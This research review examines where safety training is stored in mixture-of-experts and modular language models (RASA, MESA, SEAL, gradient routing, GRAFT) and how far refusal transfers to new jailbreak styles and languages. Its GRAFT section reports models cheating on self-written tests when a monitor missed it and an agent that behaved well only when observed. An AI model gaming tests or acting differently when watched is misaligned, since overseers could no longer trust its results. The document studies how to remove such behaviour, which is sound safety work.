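Safety training can reroute harmful requests, or it can strengthen experts that already refuse until they dominate. Liang and colleagues call both alignment shortcuts because the experts that previously answered such requests are left uncorrected. They looked for these shortcuts in OLMoE, a small open model with 16 layers that activates 8 of 64 experts in each layer.

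Researchers fine-tuned all of OLMoE's weights to refuse jailbreaks in one of three styles: scrambled text, stories nested inside stories, or persuasion. Afterwards, at least 99% of the model's answers to jailbreaks in the style it was trained on were harmless. When the researchers made the fine-tuned model use the experts that the original model had selected while processing each prompt, that share fell to between 54% and 61%.

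So part of the improvement came from rerouting and part from what the experts learned. On nested stories, the original model gave harmless answers 10% of the time, the fine-tuned model 100%, and the fine-tuned model with the old routing 54%, so about half of the improvement remained. About 40% remained for persuasion and about a quarter for scrambled text. Forcing the old routing on a retrained model could also do damage, because the new router and experts adapted to each other during training. Testing the model on ordinary questions under the old routing would measure that damage.

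Mixtral-8x7B showed a similar drop, of about 40 points. The change in routing behind the drop may be modest. In OLMoE, the experts most involved in successful jailbreaks were active only 15% to 18% less often after fine-tuning.

### Repairing chosen experts

Liang and colleagues' own method, RASA, prevents the shortcut by training the experts and the router separately:

1. Collect pairs of prompts with the same harmful aim, one worded plainly and one written as a jailbreak. Keep a pair only if the model refuses the plain version and answers the jailbreak.
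2. Score each expert by how much more often the jailbreaks use it, and select the highest-scoring ones.
3. Train only those experts to refuse the jailbreaks. The router stays frozen, so the model can't reduce its loss by rerouting.
4. Freeze the experts and train the router until its average choices on the jailbreaks resemble its choices on the plain versions.

The score in the second step is

Δ_e = P(e active | jailbreak) − P(e active | plain version)

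An expert that activates on 40% of jailbreaks and 10% of plain requests would score 0.30. The team trains for three rounds and reselects the experts for each batch.

After RASA, restoring the original routing lowered the share of harmless answers by only 4 to 6 points. A small drop was partly to be expected, since RASA hardly changes the routing. A better test was to copy only the repaired experts into the original model. This raised the share of harmless answers from 10% to 74%, so most of what the model learned was in those experts.

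Liang and colleagues also ran the reverse test. Restoring the selected experts' old weights cut the rate of harmless answers from 100% to 31%, while restoring those of an equal number of random experts left the rate at 92%. This control is weak because most of the random experts had never been trained, so restoring their old weights changed nothing.

RASA performed much worse on jailbreak styles missing from its training. The table shows results for OLMoE after training on scrambled text alone. The first three columns give the share of answers that were harmless, and the last gives the share of harmless but harmful-looking questions the model refused.

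| Weights trained | Scrambled text | Nested stories | Persuasion | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 10% | 24% | 17% |
| Selected experts and router (RASA) | 100% | 18% | 20% | 12% |
| Random experts | 100% | 96% | 84% | 34% |
| All | 99% | 100% | 98% | 72% |

In Liang and colleagues' comparison, full fine-tuning on a single jailbreak style generalized to other styles better than RASA did, although they say that RASA generalizes better. The effect of full fine-tuning carried over almost completely, but much of that was indiscriminate, since a model that refuses or fails at nearly everything will look safe on any jailbreak. The fully fine-tuned model refused most of the harmless questions, and its score on school mathematics fell from 62% to about 19%.

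The results from training random experts are harder to explain away. Refusal carried over to both new styles without hurting mathematics, although the model refused twice as many harmless questions as before. That balance was unusual, since the model refused more than 80% of the harmless questions when the team trained random experts on nested stories or persuasion. Liang and colleagues argue that random selection works through the same routing shortcut, but they report the test with restored routing only for full fine-tuning and RASA.

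RASA's failure on the new styles is unlikely to be due to their using different experts. By the team's count, RASA selected between 234 and 265 different experts in OLMoE over a whole training run, and 86% to 96% of them were in the first four layers. Those layers contain only 256 experts, so RASA must have trained at least three-quarters of them. Nested stories therefore passed through many trained weights, yet harmless answers to them rose by only 8 points. As in dense models, using the trained weights was not enough for the safety training to generalize.

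A jailbreak and its plain version differ in wording as well as in whether the model refuses, and early layers tend to respond to wording. Some of the experts selected in those layers may therefore simply process scrambled text, in which case the model could learn to refuse scrambled text more readily than harmful requests.

RASA did extend refusal to new harmful requests in a style used in training. On a separate set of requests, training on scrambled text raised the share of harmless answers from 22% to 100% for scrambled versions, but only from 25% to 30% for nested stories. Training on all three styles, with the architecture held fixed, brought the scores to 99%, 97% and 87%, so the variety of examples again made a large difference.

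### Spreading safety over more experts

*MESA* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, ICML 2026) builds on the finding in *SAFEx* (2025) that a few experts are responsible for most of a model's safety behaviour. In its measurements, general questions used a broad range of experts, while harmful requests used a narrow range. It aims to spread refusal across more experts without damaging their existing functions.

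They first trained different groups of experts to compare the costs. Experts that harmful requests already used heavily had little left to gain. Experts that harmful requests rarely used needed large changes in routing, which hurt general ability. Training experts that general questions rarely used hurt it too. The best candidates seemed to be the experts used fairly often, but not most often, on a mixture of both kinds of text. The team expressed this as a cost:

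cost(f) = 1 / ((f + a)(100 − f)²)

Here f is an expert's rank, from 0 (most used) to 100 (least used), and a is a constant. With a = 20, the cost is lowest at rank 20 and about 23 times higher at rank 90. The team chose the simplest formula with the shape they wanted, so the exact numbers have no special significance.

MESA then selects experts using optimal transport, a method for moving quantities from one distribution to another at the least cost. It balances each expert's cost against how often the original model used that expert, to keep the selection close to the original routing. Finally, it trains the selected experts and the router together. The router learns to send harmful requests to low-cost experts and to route ordinary requests as it did before.

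The team trained DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B on 15,000 safety examples and 15,000 general ones. They tested safety on datasets from other sources, including WildJailbreak and Strata, which contains harmful requests disguised as programming tasks. Each table cell gives DeepSeek's score, then Qwen's.

| Training | Safe on WildJailbreak (%) | Safe on Strata (%) | School mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
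| None | 43.4 / 75.3 | 70.5 / 88.0 | 56.0 / 96.7 |
| Supervised, all weights | 77.7 / 95.0 | 92.0 / 88.5 | 16.2 / 65.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, all weights | 44.1 / 94.4 | 64.0 / 96.0 | 59.1 / 96.4 |
| Router only | 60.2 / 84.4 | 86.0 / 78.0 | 52.9 / 82.0 |
| All experts | 83.0 / 88.5 | 93.0 / 98.5 | 8.3 / 31.2 |
| MESA | 90.9 / 97.7 | 95.0 / 99.0 | 66.1 / 96.4 |

MESA had the best safety scores here and kept mathematical ability, but it lowered Qwen's scores by about 6 points on a programming test and 5 on difficult science questions. On WildJailbreak, it beat ordinary supervised training by 13 points for DeepSeek but by under 3 for Qwen. Another table in the paper lists DeepSeek at 96.9% on WildJailbreak with the same value of a, so small differences between methods are weak evidence.

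Ordinary supervised training also carried over to unfamiliar test sets. It made DeepSeek 34 points safer on WildJailbreak, although the model lost most of its mathematical ability. Training the router alone made DeepSeek 17 points safer, which supports Liang and colleagues' claim that rerouting can improve safety scores. But the same training made Qwen 10 points less safe on Strata, which shows that rerouting has limits.

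Supervised training made Qwen about 20 points safer on WildJailbreak but only half a point safer on Strata, which looks like a failure to transfer. Sun and colleagues found that the experts Qwen used most for programming overlapped by less than 3% with those it used most for plainly worded harmful requests. Refusal learned from plain requests might therefore be in experts that Qwen mostly doesn't use for requests disguised as code. After MESA, the overlap between the experts used for programming and those used for Strata was larger, reaching 23% in DeepSeek, as one would expect if MESA had spread refusal into programming experts.

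The explanation is plausible, but routing can't be the only cause. The training method mattered at least as much as the architecture. Reinforcement learning on all the weights brought the same Qwen model to 96.0% on Strata, and supervised training of all the experts brought it to 98.5%. For DeepSeek, however, supervised training raised the Strata score by 21.5 points, while reinforcement learning lowered it by 6.5.

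### Training a part that every token uses

*SEAL* (Meng, Hindriks and colleagues, 2026) describes a third method, which avoids choosing among routed experts by training LoRA adapters on the shared experts alone and freezing everything else. The adapters contain 0.06% to 0.25% as many weights as the full models. The training data is one set of 41,251 pairs of safer and less safe answers, and the test prompts come from other datasets. The table gives harmful-response rates before and after training.

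| Model | Plain harmful requests | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 27.5% → 15.6% | 66.4% → 57.5% |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 61.3% → 8.5% | 70.1% → 46.8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 20.7% → 2.4% | 53.6% → 33.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 5.8% → 1.1% | 31.9% → 24.0% |

The average score on five tests of general ability fell by less than a point in every model. Those tests don't measure refusals of harmless requests, so some of the improvement could be over-refusal.

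In all four models, neurons that respond to harm were somewhat less common in shared experts than in routed experts. The advantage of a shared expert is that it runs on every token. Meng and colleagues tested how much that matters by training different parts of Qwen1.5-MoE on the same data, using a variant of SEAL that penalizes overwriting neurons that already respond to harm.

| Part trained | Plain harmful requests | Jailbreaks |
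|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5% | 66.4% |
| Shared experts | 13.1% | 56.5% |
| 3 routed experts, about as many weights | 22.2% | 66.0% |
| 10 routed experts, 4 to 5 times as many weights | 18.8% | 63.7% |
| Shared experts and 3 routed experts | 8.2% | 61.8% |

This is one of the better tests of whether more sharing gives more transfer, because every row uses the same pretrained model and data. Training the weights that every token uses worked better than training several times as many weights that only some tokens use. Shared weights also did better with a second training method, where the rates on plain requests were 11.7% for shared experts and 24.6% for a matching number of routed weights.

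But the routed experts may have learned less. At the end of training, the model's preference for the safer answers, measured on the training objective's scale, was 5.3 when the shared experts were trained and 3.3 when the three routed experts were trained. A routed expert processes fewer tokens, so it gets a weaker training signal. A fair comparison would first train both versions to the same level. The experiment shows that refusal can be trained efficiently into shared experts, but only suggests that it generalizes better when trained there.

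Meng and colleagues also switched off the harm-responsive neurons in the routed experts. The original DeepSeekMoE then answered 74.2% of harmful requests, compared with 13.8% for the version with trained shared experts, so the shared experts could support refusal largely by themselves. In Qwen3.5, the trained version answered more harmful requests than the original under this test (13.2% compared with 5.9%). Its shared experts are only 512 neurons wide, about a tenth of the width in Qwen1.5-MoE, and may be too small to compensate.

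RASA applies safety training to the routed experts that jailbreaks activate disproportionately, MESA to the router and a wider selection of routed experts, and SEAL to a part of the model that all inputs use. Their published scores aren't comparable because the teams used different training data, test prompts and judges. None of the teams tried training only the attention layers, which also process every token and exist even in models without shared experts.

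### How much safety depends on a few experts

RASA and MESA both rely on the idea that some experts matter much more for safety than others. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Marbut, Wheeler and Olson, June 2026) challenges the usual evidence for this idea. It reports which experts gpt-oss-20b, Mixtral-8x7B and OLMoE use for harmful and harmless requests.

When researchers counted only the router's first choice for each token in gpt-oss-20b, a few experts stood out as "safety experts", which the router chose much more often for harmful requests. But this model uses four experts per token and weights them almost equally, with the first choice getting only about 1.1 times the weight of the fourth. When the researchers counted all four, the routing entropy, which is low when a few experts take most of the tokens, rose by 38%. They concluded that most of the apparent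 concentration disappears.

Part of that rise is automatic. If the same four experts processed every token, counting only first choices could suggest that one expert did everything, while counting all four would always show at least four. Entropy also measures how widely tokens spread over the experts, whereas a safety expert is one whose use differs between harmful and harmless requests, and that difference could remain when all four are counted. The criticism therefore applies best to studies that count only first choices. RASA's score counts every selected expert, so it doesn't have this particular flaw.

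The second part of the study is stronger evidence against the idea. Marbut and colleagues weakened refusal by changing a signal taken from the output of a single expert, and tested whether signals from safety experts had more effect than those from randomly chosen experts. They did in gpt-oss-20b, but not in Mixtral or OLMoE. In Mixtral with a safety instruction in the prompt, the random experts had the larger effect on average. The researchers point out that an expert the router favours for harmful requests may help to detect harm without helping to produce the refusal.

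A single expert could still have a large effect. When the expert and location could be chosen freely, changing one expert's signal had on average 78% of the effect of changing the signal in a whole layer's output. At the location that worked best for the whole layer, the figure was 54%. Randomly chosen experts often worked as well as safety experts, and the most likely explanation is that many experts carry some of the refusal signal. When the prompt included safety instructions, changing a single expert had less effect at the whole layer's best location, which suggests that more of the refusal then came from outside the experts. Attention is an obvious candidate, but the study didn't isolate it.

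The evidence still partly supports the claim that safety behavior is concentrated in a few experts. Sun and colleagues found that disabling the 5 or 10 experts most active on harmful requests usually reduced safety more than disabling random ones. Random experts are a weak control, though, because the most active experts probably matter for many things. A stricter control would disable experts that are equally active on harmless requests.

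Harmful requests probably use some experts more than others, and refusal probably doesn't depend on all experts equally. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that a model's safety depends only on a small, identifiable set of experts. Training doesn't have to target such a set either, since researchers made models refuse more by training random experts, middle-ranking experts, shared experts or just the router.

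### Failure to transfer or fragility

These studies mostly show fragility, meaning that a safe model stops behaving safely when someone interferes with it, for example by disabling experts or forcing the old routing. Safety that depends on a few experts is easier to disrupt, which matters for open-weight models because anyone can modify them. But a fragile model can still have generalized well, since it may refuse harmful requests in every language and format as long as nobody interferes with it.

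Transfer fails when undisturbed training doesn't change behaviour on a new kind of input. The studies contain a few such failures, chiefly RASA on unfamiliar jailbreak styles and supervised training of Qwen on Strata. Successes are more common, since every method trained on general safety data improved at least some models on prompts from other sources. None of the three training studies held out a language or tool use from training, and these are the conditions that matter most for the English chat example.

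None of them gave a comparable dense model the same training either, so their results don't show that routing caused the failures. Dense models fail in similar ways. Llama 2 failed when harmful requests were written as programming tasks, and Llama-3.1-8B failed in Swahili.

Rerouting could still prevent safety training from transferring if English training steers requests away from some experts without correcting them, and Swahili requests or tool calls continue to reach those experts. Researchers could test this by training a model to refuse harmful requests in English, then recording which experts it uses for harmful requests in Swahili and with tools. If the requests it answers rely unusually heavily on the uncorrected experts, researchers could correct those experts using only English data and check whether the model refuses more harmful requests in Swahili and with tools.

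## Designs that confine learning to chosen parts

The router and the optimizer usually determine where a model stores what it learns, but developers can also choose this in advance. How broadly safety training generalizes then depends on which weights it is allowed to change and which inputs later pass through those weights.

### Gradient routing

*Gradient routing* restricts where a model learns without restricting which weights it uses. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, set out the procedure:

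1. A developer labels an example, or certain tokens in it, with the region of the network that should learn from it.
2. The model processes the example with the whole network, as usual, and computes the loss.
3. While computing the gradients, the training program multiplies them by a mask, which is usually 1 inside the region and 0 outside it.
4. The optimizer changes only the weights that still have a gradient.

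Examples without a label train the network in the ordinary way.

Cloud and colleagues put the masks on activations, which also affects what earlier layers learn. Later designs put them directly on the weights, and the effect is then easy to write down. Let m_i(x) be 1 if training on x may change weight i, and 0 if not. The kernel in the formula for a single training step becomes

K(x', x) = Σ m_i(x) (∂s(x')/∂θ_i) (∂s(x)/∂θ_i)

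Only the training example's mask appears here, so two inputs no longer have to influence each other equally. Suppose a model has three weights, with gradients (2, 1, 0) on an English request and (1, 3, 2) on a Swahili one. Without masks, K is 5 in both directions. If later Swahili training can change only the third weight, it has no first-order effect on the English answer, while English training still influences the Swahili answer by 5. In principle, developers could let refusal spread from English to Swahili and still protect the English refusal from later Swahili training. Swahili learning would be slower, because the third weight supplies only 4 of the 14 units of influence that the Swahili example has on itself.

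### How a region absorbs unlabelled examples

A region can learn more than its labels cover. In a model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed learning from the token "California" to a single number in the activations. After training, the output tokens most closely aligned with that number were variants of "California", followed by Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Florida, which the team had not routed.

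They also routed 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers of a larger model. They then deleted the neurons, repaired the model with brief training on ordinary text, and retrained it on two biology texts to see whether the knowledge came back easily. Afterward, the loss was still 0.182 higher than before the deletion on biology texts, compared with 0.032 higher on ordinary text. Excluding the 20 routed tokens from the calculation only lowered the biology figure to 0.171, so the neurons had held knowledge about more than those words. But the method was crude, because before the repair, deleting the neurons had damaged predictions of ordinary text even more than predictions of biology.

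Cloud and colleagues call this effect *absorption* and suggest that it happens in three steps. Labelled examples first build useful features in the chosen region. When the network then processes a related unlabelled example, the region is also active, and its features help predict the text. This keeps the error small, so training does little to build the same features in the rest of the network. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) gives more direct evidence. Its measurements of gradient size show that unlabelled examples of the target subject mostly updated the weights set aside for that subject.

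Absorption fails if the region doesn't run on the unlabelled examples. Cloud and colleagues compared their method, gradient routing, with DEMix, an earlier design that sends each text only through the expert for its domain. They tried to make a small model forget stories about forests and trees when only some of those stories were labelled. Under DEMix, the unlabelled forest stories went to the general expert, which learned about forests from them, so deleting the forest expert removed nothing. Gradient routing removed more than filtering out the labelled stories did, but the model performed somewhat worse on other stories.

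Learning confined to a small region can therefore generalize within a domain, as long as related inputs run through it. By the same reasoning, a refusal region trained on English could work for Swahili requests if it ran on every input, but a refusal expert that ran only on requests labelled as English could not. But these experiments confined learning about particular subjects, whereas a refusal would have to carry over between languages, which the model may represent quite differently.

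### Knowledge in removable modules

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, used gradient routing to put dangerous knowledge in parts that developers can switch off. Their method, GRAM, adds small modules to every feed-forward network before pretraining, one for each sensitive subject. The layer's output is

h_out = Σ m_i E_i(h_in)

where E_1 is the core network, which always runs, and m_i is 1 if module i is on and 0 if it is off. On virology text, the core and the virology module both run and the module always learns. The other weights learn only some of the time, with a probability that the developers choose. On general text, the core learns, and a random module sometimes runs as well so that the core gets used to having company.

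The researchers report a *compute ratio*, the fraction of an ordinary model's training compute needed to reach the same loss. A 26-million-parameter model trained on children's stories scored 0.99 on a topic whose module was on and 0.61 on a topic whose module was off. A model never trained on the second topic scored 0.65 on it. An 800-million-parameter model trained on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp also came close to models trained separately on filtered data.

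When half the training data had no labels, scores on the removed subjects were 0.60 under GRAM and 0.85 under filtering (lower means better removal). Absorption would explain the difference, but the researchers have not confirmed that directly. The separation held in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, although the researchers trained only one model of each type at 2 billion and above. Larger models also remained better than smaller ones, in absolute terms, at the subjects they were supposed to lack.

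Roland and colleagues did not test refusal with the modules on and off. They trained their models only to predict text, and they list the effect of instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback as unknown. In a blog post on the work, they say that Anthropic has not applied the method to production models, and they leave open how to instruction-tune a model that uses it.

If developers trained such a model to refuse with every module off, the core would learn to refuse, and every configuration uses the core. But switching on the virology module adds something to each layer's activations that was absent during the refusal training. It is encouraging that virology performance held steady with all four modules on, a combination that never occurred in training. However, that result concerns predicting text, and a refusal may be easier to disturb.

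If developers instead taught refusal with the virology module on, the module might store part of that training. Switching it off would then remove some of the training along with the dangerous knowledge, and the model might refuse less on other subjects. It could even become worse at recognising a dangerous virology request. Developers could test all 16 on-off combinations of four modules, but twenty modules, the most that Roland and colleagues tried with the stories, have more than a million.

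### Experts trained separately

In *Modular Deep Learning*, Pfeiffer and others proposed recombining modules that each carry one skill. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) tried this with safety as one of the skills in *Train Separately, Merge Together*. They started from a dense 7-billion-parameter chat model and independently trained four experts, for mathematics, code, tool use and safety, each alongside a frozen copy of the original feed-forward networks. They then combined the five sets of networks, averaged any other weights that had diverged, and trained a small router on 5% of the fine-tuning data.

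The safety expert learned from examples of harmful requests, jailbreaks, and harmless requests that look harmful, mixed with general chat data. The safety score averages five benchmarks, one of which tests for over-refusal.

| Model | Safety | Code | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51.3 | 11.8 | 25.3 |
| Original plus safety expert | 94.6 | 15.7 | 21.1 |
| Original plus mathematics, code and tool experts | 74.9 | 48.3 | 45.8 |
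| All five combined | 94.0 | 49.9 | 45.6 |
| One dense model retrained on all the fine-tuning data | 92.8 | 43.6 | 45.3 |

Combining the experts therefore barely reduced safety. Later changes to the other experts also had little effect; replacing the code expert with a better one lowered the safety score only from 94.3 to 94.0. Averaging separately trained dense models into one, with no experts, gave a safety score of only 78.5.

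This design is less confined than it sounds, because in the full version all five experts run on every token and the router only sets their weights. The safety expert learned from its own data but can influence any answer, so it works as a shared part. When Morrison and colleagues let the router use only one expert per token, the safety score fell to 86.5, while the mathematics score fell from 56.2 to 12.2. The router had seen safety examples in training and may simply recognise typical harmful requests. A request for malicious code in an unfamiliar format would be harder, because the router might give most of the weight to the code expert. The published averages don't isolate such requests.

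Much of the rise from 51.3 to 74.9 without any safety expert probably came from the general chat data in every expert's training. The mathematics expert scored 43.2 on safety when trained on mathematics alone and 72.7 with the chat data added. Including some general examples in each module's training may be an easy way to give all of them a minimum of safety.

Complete confinement also made some skills impossible to learn. With the embeddings and output layer frozen, the tool expert scored 20.3 on tool use, about the same as with no training, compared with 46.4 when they were trainable. Reinforcement learning on mathematics made no progress until the team unfroze the shared layers. The safety expert learned to refuse with its attention layers frozen, so refusal seems easier to confine to a separate part than some other skills, at least when the model learns it from supervised examples.

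### An adapter for each step of safety reasoning

*Mixture of insighTful Experts (MoTE)* (Liu, Gou and colleagues, 2025) divides the work by stages of an answer instead of by subject. The model analyses the risks in a question, writes guidance for a safe answer, and then writes the answer. Each stage has its own LoRA adapter, and all three share another. The team trained the adapters on 6,000 examples that the model had largely written itself, and tested different arrangements of them on a 7-billion-parameter model without safety training.

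| Adapters | Harmless answers |
|---|---|
| One for everything | 90.89% |
| One for everything, twice the size | 91.02% |
| Several, chosen for each token by a router | 92.60% |
| One per stage plus a shared one | 94.45% |
| One per stage, none shared | 87.45% |

Removing the shared adapter lowered the score by 7 points. It also reduced the model's capacity, because only one adapter was then active at a time. But the version with one adapter for everything also has only one active, and it scored higher than the version with separate stages and no sharing, so reduced capacity is unlikely to explain the whole drop. The versions also differ in training data, since each separate adapter learned from only part of the text and the single adapter learned from all of it.

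Three entirely separate models, one per stage, gave safer answers than one model trained on everything, so separation wasn't harmful in itself. Liu and colleagues suggest that the stages partly conflict and work best when they can specialise while sharing some training. Information also passes between the stages as text, because the model can read its own analysis when it writes the answer.

A Swahili request would pass through the same adapters as an English one, so this design doesn't restrict transfer between languages. The harmlessness figures don't measure this transfer, because the training and test questions came from the same dataset.

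### The case for confinement

Advocates of selective modularity see limited generalization as useful, because models generalize from bad lessons as well as good ones. Developers often reward bad behaviour by mistake, and penalising the cases they catch can teach a model to misbehave where they don't look. With gradient routing, developers can instead confine what the model learns from those cases to one part of the model, and later delete that part.

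Cloud and colleagues demonstrated gradient routing, which confines learning to chosen parts of a network, with a small simulated agent that earned rewards for reaching either of two squares. They wanted it to reach only one of them, but could observe which one it reached only some of the time, and the agent could tell when it was being observed. Under ordinary penalties, it learned to avoid the bad square when observed and to go to it otherwise. With gradient routing, they trained a separate module for each square and then used only the module for the good one. Observing the agent 5% of the time, they got about the same results as other methods did at 30%.

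*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to language models. Its method, GRAFT, adds two adapters to a frozen model, one to keep and one to delete. Both run while the model attempts a task. If a monitor flags an attempt as cheating, only the adapter to be deleted learns from it. Otherwise both learn. The adapter to be kept also does some training alone, on tasks that don't allow cheating, because it will run alone after release.

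In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B solved arithmetic puzzles by writing both a solution and the test that checked it. It could cheat by writing a test that always passes, removing a rule from the test, or substituting an easier puzzle. The monitor caught only the first kind of cheating. Penalizing flagged attempts eliminated always-passing tests, but the model then learned to remove the rule, which it did in about 26% of attempts. With GRAFT, the model cheated in up to 38% of attempts during training and almost never after the team deleted the adapter. Its solve rate was also about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When the model was trained without routing, deleting the same adapter left cheating at about 22%, so the reduction depended on routing.

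The unflagged kinds of cheating never became common in the GRAFT run, so that experiment doesn't show that the deleted adapter had absorbed them. Tests that always passed already earned full reward, so the model had no reason to look for other ways to cheat. Results from six simpler environments are better evidence. In one, the model earned extra reward for using words such as "actually" and "indeed", and the monitor never flagged "indeed". In all six, flagging some forms of cheating was enough to suppress the unflagged forms. But the team also penalised flagged cheating in the version of the model they kept, so routing may not explain the whole effect.

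Ward and colleagues also trained Qwen3-32B on coding transcripts that contained cheating. The model trained with GRAFT never cheated when prompted to, and it solved as many problems as a model trained on perfectly filtered transcripts. In an online discussion of *Gradient Routing*, one of its researchers had doubted that fine-tuning could achieve the method's more ambitious goals, because a trained model already has established ways of representing concepts. The GRAFT result shows that confinement can work during fine-tuning for at least one newly reinforced behaviour.

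Gradient routing needs a usable signal of which behaviour is bad. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* describes an attempt to replace labelled examples with an adapter initially biased towards cheating. This suppressed about 63% of the cheating, while methods that used labels suppressed nearly all of it.

Confinement can also stop good behaviour from generalizing. If developers confine honesty training to a module for medicine, the model won't be any more honest about law. Honesty is also hard to assign to one domain. GRAFT avoids much of this problem by confining what the model learns from flagged cheating and letting ordinary attempts train the part that developers keep. That seems a better goal than separating everything, though it depends on the monitor catching enough of the bad behaviour to start absorption.

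### Models that keep learning after release

Safety training usually comes near the end of a model's development, and developers then test a fixed model. A model that learns from its work after release doesn't fit this pattern. In the 2026 conference talk *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Chan points out that many alignment and evaluation techniques assume a single, unchanging base model.

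The main worry is that a model's later learning comes from whatever its work rewards. A sales agent might learn to exaggerate because exaggeration closes deals. This argument is based on how training works and doesn't establish how often the problem would occur. The closest measurements come from deliberately fine-tuning models on bad examples. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the same bad medical advice damaged one model's behaviour widely and another's mostly within medicine.

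Confining updates should limit such damage. The sparse memory experiments support this for factual knowledge and general abilities, but they didn't test whether refusals survive. Confinement could also keep a useful correction from generalizing. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong database at one company and learns to ask before deleting anything. If training changes only the memory entries the agent reads when handling databases, it may still delete a folder of emails without asking. If each company has its own adapter, the lesson can't affect any other company's agent. The adapter claim follows from the mathematics, but the memory claim is a testable prediction.

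An agent can also learn by writing notes and loading them in later sessions. The weights don't change, and people can read, correct or delete the notes, which makes a bad lesson easier to find and remove. A correction can reach any session that loads the note, even in another language, if the model understands and follows it. A bad lesson can spread the same way, and could do so quickly if thousands of copies of an agent share their notes.

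Continued learning can also undo confinement. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned their models on about half a million tokens of a removed subject. The removal held up much better than removal by a method that suppresses knowledge after training. But they expect partial recovery with substantially more data, even in models that had never seen the subject. If a model released without its virology module keeps learning from its users, it might slowly relearn virology.

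Tests before release can't easily reproduce months of accumulated experience. Developers could instead repeat the same refusal tests on the updated model at regular intervals, both in contexts where it has learned a lot and in contexts where it has learned little. They would also need to keep earlier versions to undo a bad update.

### A worked example with ten modules

Suppose a model has ten modules for domains such as medicine, law and coding, plus a shared trunk that includes the attention layers, embeddings and output layer. Each request passes through the trunk and one module, chosen by a fixed label. Developers teach the model to refuse harmful requests in three domains and test it in the other seven. The refusal rates below are invented.

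| Weights trained | Three trained domains | Seven other domains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| Three modules, trunk frozen | 95% | 20% |
| Three modules and trunk | 95% | 50% |
| Trunk only | 90% | 70% |

With the trunk frozen, the refusal rate in the other seven domains has to stay at 20%, so that run only checks the set-up and can't show how well refusal could generalize. A rise by more than chance would suggest a mistake in the set-up, such as a layer the developers forgot to freeze or a label that sent requests to the wrong module.

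When the trunk is trained as well, any improvement in the seven other domains must come through it. Here those domains gain 30 points and the three trained ones gain 75, so 40% of the improvement transfers. If nothing transferred, the developers could restore the three original modules and keep the trained trunk. If refusal in those three domains then fell to 20%, that would suggest it had been learned in the modules. If refusal stayed high, the trunk must have learned something that works with the three original modules but not with the other seven.

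Training the trunk alone might transfer more, as in the last row. When the three modules can learn too, they may quickly produce most of the refusals themselves, so the error shrinks and the trunk stops learning. Absorption would then work against the developers by keeping the refusal behavior in the modules instead of the trunk. We don't know whether real models behave this way, but the extra run needed to test it takes little compute.

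The result could also depend on which three domains are used for training. One remedy is to number the ten domains in a circle and train on domains 1 to 3, then 2 to 4, and so on. After ten runs, each domain will have been used for training three times and held out seven times. With 200 harmful requests per domain, a refusal rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, which is small enough to show whether transfer reaches all seven held-out domains or only those most similar to the training domains.

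### The designs compared

The expectations in this table are mostly inferences from how each design works, because few of the experiments tested whether refusal carries over to new conditions.

| Design | What inputs share | Expected reach of a safety lesson | What to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient routing to a region that always runs | The whole network in use, but only chosen weights learn from labelled data | Related inputs, including unlabelled ones | Refusal in new languages and formats, with the region on and deleted |
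| Removable knowledge modules (GRAM) | The core and attention layers | All configurations if the core learns it; only some if a module does | Refusal in every combination of modules |
| One adapter to keep and one to delete (GRAFT) | Both adapters in training, one after release | Good behaviour stays; flagged bad behaviour and similar kinds go | Kinds of cheating that the monitor missed, in new tasks |
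| Separately trained experts, all active | Attention layers and every expert | Any input on which the router gives the safety expert enough weight | Harmful requests that resemble another expert's subject |
| One adapter per reasoning stage plus a shared one (MoTE) | The original weights and all the adapters | All requests that go through the same stages | Other languages, and answers that skip a stage |
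| One adapter per task or customer | The original weights, but no updated ones | Only inputs that use the same adapter | Refusal under each adapter separately |
| Sparse memory that keeps learning | Most weights, and any memory entries that both inputs read | Inputs that read the updated entries | Corrections in new contexts, and old refusals after each update |
| Notes that the agent writes and reads | All the weights, and the notes that a session loads | Sessions that load the note, if the model follows it | The same request with and without the note |
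| Entirely separate models | No weights | None, unless each model gets its own training | Every model separately |
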